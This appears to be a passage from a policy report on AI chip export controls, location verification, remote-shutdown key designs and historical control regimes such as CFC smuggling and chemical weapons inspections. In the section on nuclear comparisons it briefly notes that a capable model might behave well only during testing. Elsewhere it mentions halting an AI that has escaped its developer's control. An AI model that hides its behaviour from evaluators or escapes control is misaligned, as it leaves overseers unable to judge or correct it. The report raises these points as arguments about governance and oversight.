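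In December 2024 American officials advised people to use encrypted messaging apps, whose messages a telephone company cannot read. The FBI had complained for years that such apps blocked its investigations.

Police have used the wiretap law in tens of thousands of cases, so Salt Typhoon alone does not show that the law was a mistake. The Greek case is a stronger warning, because the switches could tap calls but had no working record of who was tapping them.

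### How to check where a chip is

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer urges caution about governing AI the way governments governed encryption, and finds that physical things are much easier to control than nonphysical ones. Chips are physical, and checking a chip's location need not weaken any of its functions.

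The usual proposal is to locate a chip by timing its reply to a message. A computer at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored inside it and sends back. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the reply arrives four milliseconds after the number was sent, the chip must be within 400 kilometres of the computer. An owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't make it arrive sooner.

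Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Singapore from Shanghai, but not always from the Malaysian data centres across the strait. A smuggler who extracted a chip's secret key could also respond to the location check from a permitted location, and TEE.fail showed that people with physical access can extract such keys from some processors.

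### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

The Chip Security Act, which was still a bill on December 3, 2026, would require location checks on exported AI chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced a House version a week later. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House version 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* lists passage by both chambers as pending.

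Supporters have tried to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Senators were expected to include it in July, and in November it was still one of three chip bills being considered for the Senate's version. On December 3 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee backed the measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). That day, the head of an AI safety advocacy group put the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures under discussion would pass as high as 65%, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

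Accounts of the bill's contents differ partly because there are several versions. PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act* describes Cotton's version, which would give companies 180 days to add location checks. An amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) posted in June would give the Commerce Department a year to write a final rule. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections and company attestations as other options, so the checks might not involve signals from the chip.

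The bill would not mandate remote shutdown. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects that officials would have to assess whether chips also need ways to verify their workload, slow down or shut off. But FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026), which supports the House bill, points to a clause that bars the required mechanisms from affecting how a chip functions. If that clause survives, the government could use these mechanisms to locate a chip but not to stop it.

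### How location checks could grow into usage checks

Nvidia has started checking where its chips are without waiting for Congress. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, an optional tool for customers to monitor their own chips. On November 30, 2026, it said it would make the tool mandatory for companies outside the United States that rent out its chips. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips and that its records feed Commerce Department audits. This is a mild case of purpose creep, since a service for customers became a way of policing them within a year, but it is easy to defend given the scale of smuggling.

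The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, says that checking a chip's location by signal protects privacy without enabling government surveillance. That is fair for the check itself, which tells officials roughly where a chip is and nothing about what it computes. But another new rule depends on who is using the chip. Since November 19, 2026, overseas data centres have needed a US licence to supply more than 12 million points of processing performance to companies based in China, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). An H100 scores about 15,800 points in the Commerce Department's earlier chip rules, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s.

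A location check would not reveal that a company in Shanghai was using a chip in Malaysia. To enforce the rule, officials need customer records, and Nvidia reportedly now demands customer lists before it allocates chips. If customers lie, officials may next want the chip to report what it is doing, or to block certain work. The export rules on encryption also had an understandable aim at first, but they affected what went into a product that ordinary people relied on.

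### China's questions to Nvidia

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, and said that American experts had described Nvidia's location and remote shutdown technology as mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor that would let someone control them remotely. In a later blog post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, the company's chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a hidden switch would help hackers and hostile governments.

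Nobody has publicly produced evidence of such a switch in the H20. China also had another reason to raise doubts, since it wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. But the suspicion was not absurd. In August 2025 Reuters reported that American officials had secretly placed tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. Chinese buyers may not have been reassured that the devices were in the shipments and not in Nvidia's chips.

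The dispute shows that a proposed control can do damage before anyone builds it. If customers believe that an American chip might stop working during a crisis, they have a reason to buy a rival's. The United States would then lose sales and the ability to track those customers' chips. Supporters of the Chip Security Act answer that reliable location checks would let the government approve more exports, which would help American companies. Both effects are plausible, and which is larger probably depends on whether buyers trust that the check does nothing except locate the chip.

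### Plan A's power to halt a data centre

Remote shutdown can be useful. CNN reported that Russian troops stole nearly $5 million of farm machinery from a dealer in Melitopol, Ukraine, in 2022, and that the dealer tracked it to Chechnya and locked it remotely. AI chips that could be shut down remotely would be worth much less to smugglers.

Engineers could build a shutdown in two ways, each with a different weakness. A chip might run until it receives an order to stop, but a smuggler could block the order by disconnecting the chip. Or it might run only while it holds a permit that the authorities renew every few weeks. Smugglers would find that harder to defeat, but if a hacker or a software fault prevented renewals, honest owners' chips would stop too.

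Plan A would install software that lets either the United States or China halt the work in a data centre. The main advantage is that if one government caught the other cheating, it could stop the forbidden work without sabotage or missiles. If the accusation proved false, the owner could resume a training run with little lost progress, because developers regularly save copies of a model as it trains.

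A halt would do much more harm in a data centre that served customers. For comparison, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024 crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, fewer than 1% of the world's total, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. One insurer estimated the loss to the largest American companies at $5.4 billion. CrowdStrike had meant no harm and withdrew the update within about an hour and a half.

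The loss would grow as companies gave more work to AI. The US economy produces roughly $80 billion of goods and services a day. If AI did a tenth of that work, a complete AI outage would cost about $8 billion a day, not counting the lost output of people who could not work without it. People could also die in some failures, for instance if a hospital had no staff left who could do a job by hand.

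Either government could misuse the power deliberately. If war over Taiwan seemed near, each might want to switch off the other's data centres before its own were switched off. A president could threaten a shutdown in a trade dispute. Criminals might steal the credentials and demand a ransom, and a spy might recruit somebody who held them. Nvidia would be an obvious target if it ran the system. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive denied giving sensitive information to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. American intelligence officials reportedly suspect the former executive of links to Chinese intelligence.

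### One key or two

Requiring both governments to agree would make a wrongful halt much less likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each government has a 2% chance a year of ordering a wrongful halt, through error, theft or malice, and a 20% chance of failing to act in a real emergency. If the two act independently:

| Who must order the halt | Wrongful halt in a given year | No halt in a real emergency |
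|---|---|---|
| Either government | 4% | 4% |
| Both governments | 0.04% | 36% |

Two keys work best when both governments want the same thing, such as stopping an AI that has escaped its developer's control, and worst when one government is cheating and would refuse to turn its key. This is presumably why Plan A gives each side its own key. Assuming that the two keys would fail independently is also optimistic, since a single software flaw could let a hacker bypass both.

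In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while two federal agencies each held half of the key needed to decrypt them. A year later Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could keep the encryption while blocking the government's access. Few people bought the chip, so nobody learned whether the agencies would have kept their halves of the key safe.

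A compromise for AI would let either government pause a training cluster for perhaps three days, but require both to agree to anything longer. Three days would be long enough to send inspectors, but too short for either country to coerce the other by disrupting its economy. Each government could have a fixed number of pauses a year. Data centres that serve hospitals, banks and power companies could be exempt, but then inspectors would have to check that nobody was using them to train a forbidden model.

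Location checks that cannot shut chips down are safer still. A hacker who broke into such a system could, at worst, send false reports and steal a list of data centres, which an attacker could use. The checks would be enough for export controls, whose purpose is to find missing chips. A treaty that must stop a forbidden run within days would also need the host country's cooperation or the use of force.

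Open inspection could help with either system if engineers dismantled randomly chosen chips, as they would monitoring devices. But an H100 has 80 billion transistors, and Nvidia cannot prove to a determined sceptic that none of them hides a switch. Engineers could more easily examine a separate device that only cut the connections between groups of chips and was simple enough for both countries to understand completely. Owners could also remove this device when the agreement ended, whereas a switch inside the chips would remain as long as anyone used them.

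## Controls that did less harm, and how far the comparison with AI holds

Most of the regimes described so far are famous because they went badly, so anyone who judged all controls by them would overestimate the harm controls do. Suppose there were 200 control regimes, 40 of which did serious damage, and historians wrote one book on each of 30 harmful regimes and 10 of the others. Somebody who read all the books would think that three quarters of control regimes do serious damage, when only a fifth do.

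Famous failures can also mislead people about causes. If officials kept secrets in most of the harmful regimes, a reader might blame secrecy without knowing that it was just as common in the harmless ones.

Two treaties with much better reputations are the Montreal Protocol, which phased out gases that destroy the ozone layer, and the Chemical Weapons Convention. This report includes them because of those reputations, so they can't show how often controls go well either. To estimate that, someone would have to list control regimes before looking at how they turned out. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) does something like this for limits on weapons, from ancient prohibitions to modern treaties, and includes the failures. But it examines whether states held back, not what other effects the limits had.

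### Smuggled refrigerants

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap gases used in refrigerators, car air conditioners and spray cans. High in the atmosphere they release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required rich countries to phase out CFCs first and gave developing countries ten extra years. The European Union banned most production in 1995, and the United States followed in 1996.

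By then a black market already existed. Americans were still driving 80 million cars built before 1994, whose air conditioners used CFCs, and factories in Russia and China were still making the gas. *U.S. Authorities Try to Put Freon Black Market on Ice* (Los Angeles Times, January 1997) reported that smugglers bought the gas for as little as $2 a pound and sold it for up to ten times as much. Some used drug traffickers' routes through Mexico. Officials estimated that at least 20 million pounds, or about 9,000 tonnes, had entered the country illegally in 1996. They had seized only 1.5 million pounds since 1994. *Crime and Crime Again* (2023), by the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency, cites a Florida prosecutor who said that CFCs were the most valuable contraband passing through the port of Miami after cocaine.

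The black market in CFCs began much as bootlegging did, but it stayed far smaller. Americans used roughly 300,000 tonnes of CFCs for all purposes in 1986, and the amount smuggled in 1996 equaled about 3% of that. By contrast, Miron and Zwiebel estimate that drinking under Prohibition recovered to 60 or 70% of its earlier level. The smugglers' share of the market for car air conditioning was surely larger than 3%, but even there they faced a limit that bootleggers did not. Drivers didn't care which gas cooled their cars, and converting an old car to a safer gas cost $300 at most, so smugglers could not charge much more than that. Demand also fell every year as drivers scrapped their old cars.

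Enforcement was fairly mild too. Between 1998 and mid-2003, 119 people pleaded guilty or lost their cases in American courts. Their prison sentences totaled 76 years, an average of about eight months each. The government prosecuted importers and dealers but not drivers. It may still have charged some people unfairly. The president of a recycling firm, one of 15 people indicted in January 1997, said that he had followed every guideline and that officials had mishandled his paperwork.

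The Environmental Investigation Agency credits American prosecutions and new European rules with shrinking the trade by the late 1990s. But smuggling returned when governments restricted hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced many CFCs because they spare the ozone layer, but which warm the climate. As the European Union prepared to cut the supply by 37% in 2018, prices rose to between six and 13 times their earlier level and illegal trade surged. People who said they were experienced smugglers told undercover investigators that they routinely bribed border officials. This is better evidence than a comparison with Prohibition that high prices cause smuggling, because the goods and methods were nearly the same as in the 1990s.

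### Secret production in China

In the 2010s somebody started making CFC-11, a banned gas, again. The amount in the air had been falling since the 1990s, but after 2012 it fell more slowly than it should have. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, combined air samples from a South Korean and a Japanese island with models of how the wind carries gases. They found that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This increase explained at least 40 to 60% of the global rise in emissions. They could not say where the rest came from, because many regions have no suitable monitoring station nearby.

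By 2019 emissions from eastern China had returned to their earlier level, probably because scientists published the evidence and the Chinese government and industry acted on it. Discovering the cheating did not require searching factories, and nobody proposed sanctions or air strikes.

However, scientists did not report the global rise until 2018, about five years after it began. That delay is tolerable for a gas that does its damage over decades, but monitoring that slow would be useless against an AI training run that takes a few weeks. The treaty also has not stopped every emission. *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) points to industrial sources that are still slowing recovery.

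### What the Montreal Protocol achieved

The most direct evidence that the treaty worked is the fall in ozone-destroying substances above Antarctica. Since 2000, they have fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole appeared, according to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the UN's weather agency, WMO. The size of the ozone hole also varies with the weather. In 2026 it was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring because of unusually strong polar winds, but it would have been larger without the cuts in these substances (CIRES's *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record* (2026)).

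*Protecting the ozone layer is delivering vast health benefits* (Hosansky, 2021) describes a computer simulation of Americans born between 1890 and 2100. The simulation suggests that the treaty and its later amendments will prevent 443 million cases of skin cancer and 2.3 million skin cancer deaths in the United States alone. More than half of the estimated benefit comes from the amendments, which extended the controls to more gases and brought deadlines forward as scientists learned more.

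These figures almost certainly overstate the treaty's net effect, because the simulation compares it with a world that never controlled the gases, where ultraviolet radiation triples by 2080. Governments would surely have acted long before then, and the United States had already banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. But even if the treaty prevents only a tenth of those deaths, it will save about 230,000 American lives, far more than smuggling and enforcement can have killed.

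The rule also did some harm to asthma patients. When the American exemption for asthma inhalers ended after 2008, cheap generic inhalers containing CFCs left the market, and patients had to buy more expensive ones.

### Chemical weapons and the factories that could make them

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans all its members from making, keeping or using chemical weapons. The NPT, by contrast, gives five countries a permanent right to keep nuclear weapons. Eight members of the chemical weapons treaty declared stocks, according to NACWC, the Indian agency that carries out the treaty. In July 2023 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which runs the inspections, confirmed that the last of the 72,304 declared tonnes had been destroyed (OPCW (2023)). The United States finished last, eleven years after the treaty's final deadline.

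Many ordinary companies make or use chemicals that could go into a weapon, so inspectors visit civilian factories as well. By August 2015 they had carried out 3,000 of these inspections, at a rate of 241 a year, and more than 80 countries had factories covered by the rules (OPCW). Chemical companies had helped governments write those rules. Inspectors mainly check for listed chemicals, and during the most intrusive inspections a host may cover equipment, put away documents and log off computers. This is an encouraging precedent for AI, since it shows that companies with valuable secrets will let inspectors in if the inspectors look for something specific.

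The hardest inspections, though, have never taken place. Any member can demand a short-notice visit to a suspicious site in another member's territory, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years. American law lets the president refuse such a visit on national security grounds. Routine inspections may have gone smoothly partly because they avoided the military sites that caused so much trouble in Iraq.

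Governments also gave up weapons they valued little. Scharre and Lamberth found that most successful bans cover weapons that are not especially effective. They consider a weapon's military value the most important influence on whether states want a ban. Modern armies can protect themselves against gas and have better ways to kill. The treaty is therefore weak evidence that the same governments would give up a technology they expected to make them richer and stronger.

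### The failure in Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 to avoid American air strikes, after rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to destroy. International investigators concluded that the Syrian air force later dropped sarin and chlorine on its opponents. Chlorine was especially hard to control because cities need it to purify water.

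Inspectors reported gaps in Syria's declaration for years but could not search freely. They found hidden weapons only after President Bashar al-Assad fell from power in December 2024. In May 2026 a team uncovered undeclared munitions, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta (Global Issues, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). By September the new government had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014 (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026). In November the head of the inspectorate praised Syria's cooperation, according to the country's state news agency (Ibrahim, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, 2026).

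The treaty did not cause the later gas attacks. Removing 1,300 tonnes of chemicals probably saved lives, although nobody can know whether American strikes in 2013 would have deterred Assad more effectively. Inspectors in Syria could not prove the existence of real weapons, the reverse of the problem in Iraq, where governments went to war over weapons that did not exist. Demanding stronger evidence before acting makes a mistaken war less likely, but it also makes it more likely that real weapons will be left in place, unless inspectors get better access.

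### Features that seem to decide how much harm follows

Comparing the treaties with the bans on alcohol and drugs suggests seven features that affect how much harm a control does. The table below covers only bans on products, so it leaves out the surveillance that followed the September 11 attacks. Iraq's disarmament was a way of enforcing such bans and is mostly relevant to what inspections reveal.

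Two of the sources for AI's position criticize nuclear comparisons: Afina and Lewis's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) and *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest essay in AI Frontiers.

| Feature | Alcohol and drugs | Nuclear weapons | CFCs | Chemical weapons | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Very many | A few states | Few large firms at first | Few for weapons, many for ingredients | Few for the best chips, per AI Frontiers |
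| Legal substitutes | Weak ones, such as near-beer | An ally's protection, for some | Good ones within years | Other weapons | Today's models, unless a ban covers them too, as Reason says the Sanders-Casar bill would |
| Demand | Strong | Strong in a few states | Weak once substitutes existed | Weak | Strong, judging by Epoch AI's smuggling estimate |
| Telling dangerous use from ordinary use | Hard | Possible by measuring material | Rarely necessary, since most uses released the gas | Easy for sarin, hard for chlorine | Hard, because AI is general-purpose software, per Afina and Lewis |
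| What inspection reveals | Private lives | Some military secrets | Little, if air samples are enough | Some trade secrets | Possibly enough for espionage, per Friedman |
| Duties | Same for all citizens | Heavier for states without the bomb | Heavier for rich states | Equal | Equal limits on training in MIRI's draft, but outsiders lose access to chips, per Scher and colleagues |
| Main target of enforcement | Individuals | States | Firms | States and firms | Firms, though the Sanders-Casar bill could reach individuals, per Reason |

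Four histories cannot show how much each of the seven features matters, because several features differ at once. Changes within a single history provide some evidence. Smuggling of refrigerants rose and fell with the price gap while enforcement kept targeting the same kinds of firms, so demand and substitutes probably matter a great deal. Today's models, if they stayed legal, would be an adequate substitute for most customers, but not for a government that wanted superintelligence for its military.

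Unequal duties do less harm when powerful countries accept the heavier share. Under the Montreal Protocol, rich countries phased out CFCs first and paid into a fund that helped others follow. China used money from the fund to close its CFC plants by 2007, three years ahead of schedule. But the later deadlines for some countries also gave smugglers a source of CFCs. China's legal production grew from 4,500 tonnes in 1986 to 44,000 in 1996, and in the late 1990s a kilogram that cost $2 there could sell for $35 in Europe. If the United States and China stopped large training runs first, as MIRI proposes, dealers in countries that could still buy chips freely might likewise resell them to banned projects.

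How much harm a control does also depends on whether the rule-breakers are a few companies or millions of customers. In the 1990s, police could leave alone drivers who used CFCs in their car air conditioners, because the chemicals came through importers who kept shipping records. Only a few companies train the most capable AI, but controls can focus on them only while dangerous training needs thousands of chips.

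Of the technologies compared here, AI is the hardest to inspect. Air monitoring can detect emissions from a CFC factory, and chemical inspectors can test a sample for sarin, but neither method has an equivalent for a training run. Methods for checking a data centre without exposing its secrets are still immature.

### The dispute over nuclear comparisons

Proposals to prevent an AI catastrophe borrow heavily from nuclear history, and scholars disagree about whether they should. Afina and Lewis argue that an inspectorate like the IAEA works because bombs need rare materials that leave measurable traces, and software does not. AI Frontiers adds that a country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, and that even a crude one changes the country's position in the world. AI's value rises gradually with performance, so there may be no single point at which a treaty should stop it. *Why the IAEA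 model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* (Stewart, 2023) stresses politics, arguing that states act together only after they agree that a threat is real, and that they have not agreed on the threat from AI. President Trump's opposition in September 2026 to international control of AI suggests that they still haven't.

These are good objections to copying the IAEA. They are weaker against a ban on superintelligence, because the AI Frontiers essay concedes that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting lead, which is much closer to the all-or-nothing value of a bomb. The critics also rely on analogies. Both essays recommend copying the US Food and Drug Administration instead. That assumes testers can find out whether an AI model is dangerous before its release, as they usually can with a medicine. But a capable model might behave well only during testing.

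In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA at the University of Vienna, questions the critics' picture of nuclear technology, saying that the technology came with no clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses. Most proliferation crises were disputes about where the line was, and governments settled it through long political, legal and technical negotiations. They adopted the controls they could agree on, which were not always the most reliable. India's "peaceful nuclear explosive" of 1974 and the long argument over Iran's right to enrich uranium both fit this account well.

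If Röhrlich is right, the lack of an agreed line for AI today is a poor reason to give up on negotiating one. But nuclear negotiators could base their line on something that doesn't change. Uranium enriched to 90% will be as useful for a bomb in 2050 as it was in 1950, while a fixed limit on AI training protects less each year. AI negotiators would have to keep moving the line, and each move could reopen the argument.

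Hatz offers the broadest defence of comparing AI with nuclear weapons, based on a review of 43 works. Researchers often use nuclear history in ways that do not depend on AI resembling those weapons. They borrow concepts such as deterrence, learn from plans that failed, and cite old proposals for international control to show that governments once took radical ideas seriously.

The review also has a selection problem. Hatz left out works that discussed the comparison without studying a nuclear case closely, and works that made no recommendations for AI. Writers who thought the comparison useless would seldom have qualified, so the 43 works included probably make it look more useful than a wider sample would. Using old proposals to make new ones respectable is also somewhat suspect. The Baruch Plan, for example, doesn't show that international control of nuclear weapons would have worked, because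 nobody tried it.

### How much similarity a conclusion needs

A past case can support a warning that some harm could happen even if it has relatively little in common with AI. Hatz describes a study by the philosopher Toby Ord, who examined how Soviet spies got secrets out of the Manhattan Project despite its extraordinary security. Ord concluded that the key ideas behind advanced AI would leak too, leaving the leading team little time to work on safety before rivals caught up. His argument would hold even if chips were nothing like uranium, because it requires only that several people know an idea and that one of them can pass it on.

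Predicting the size of a harm takes much more evidence. The black markets in CFCs and alcohol grew in similar ways, but bootleggers replaced a far larger share of earlier consumption than CFC smugglers did. Forecasting evasion of an AI ban from either case would require showing that demand, prices and enforcement would also be similar. The same caution applies to estimates of deaths or costs.

The claim that an institution will work for AI because it worked elsewhere is the hardest kind to support, since a single missing condition can make the institution fail. The chemical inspectorate had specific substances to look for, cooperative companies, and governments that hardly wanted the weapons. An AI inspectorate might have cooperative companies and still fail because governments want the technology too much. A critic needs to find only one such gap, so differences between AI and nuclear technology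 can be as informative as similarities.

A past case can serve as a warning even if it only slightly resembles the new one, so anyone can assemble a long list of warnings against almost any control. In 1987 a well-informed opponent of the Montreal Protocol could have predicted smuggling, secret factories and more expensive medicine. All of these happened, and the treaty was still clearly worth having.
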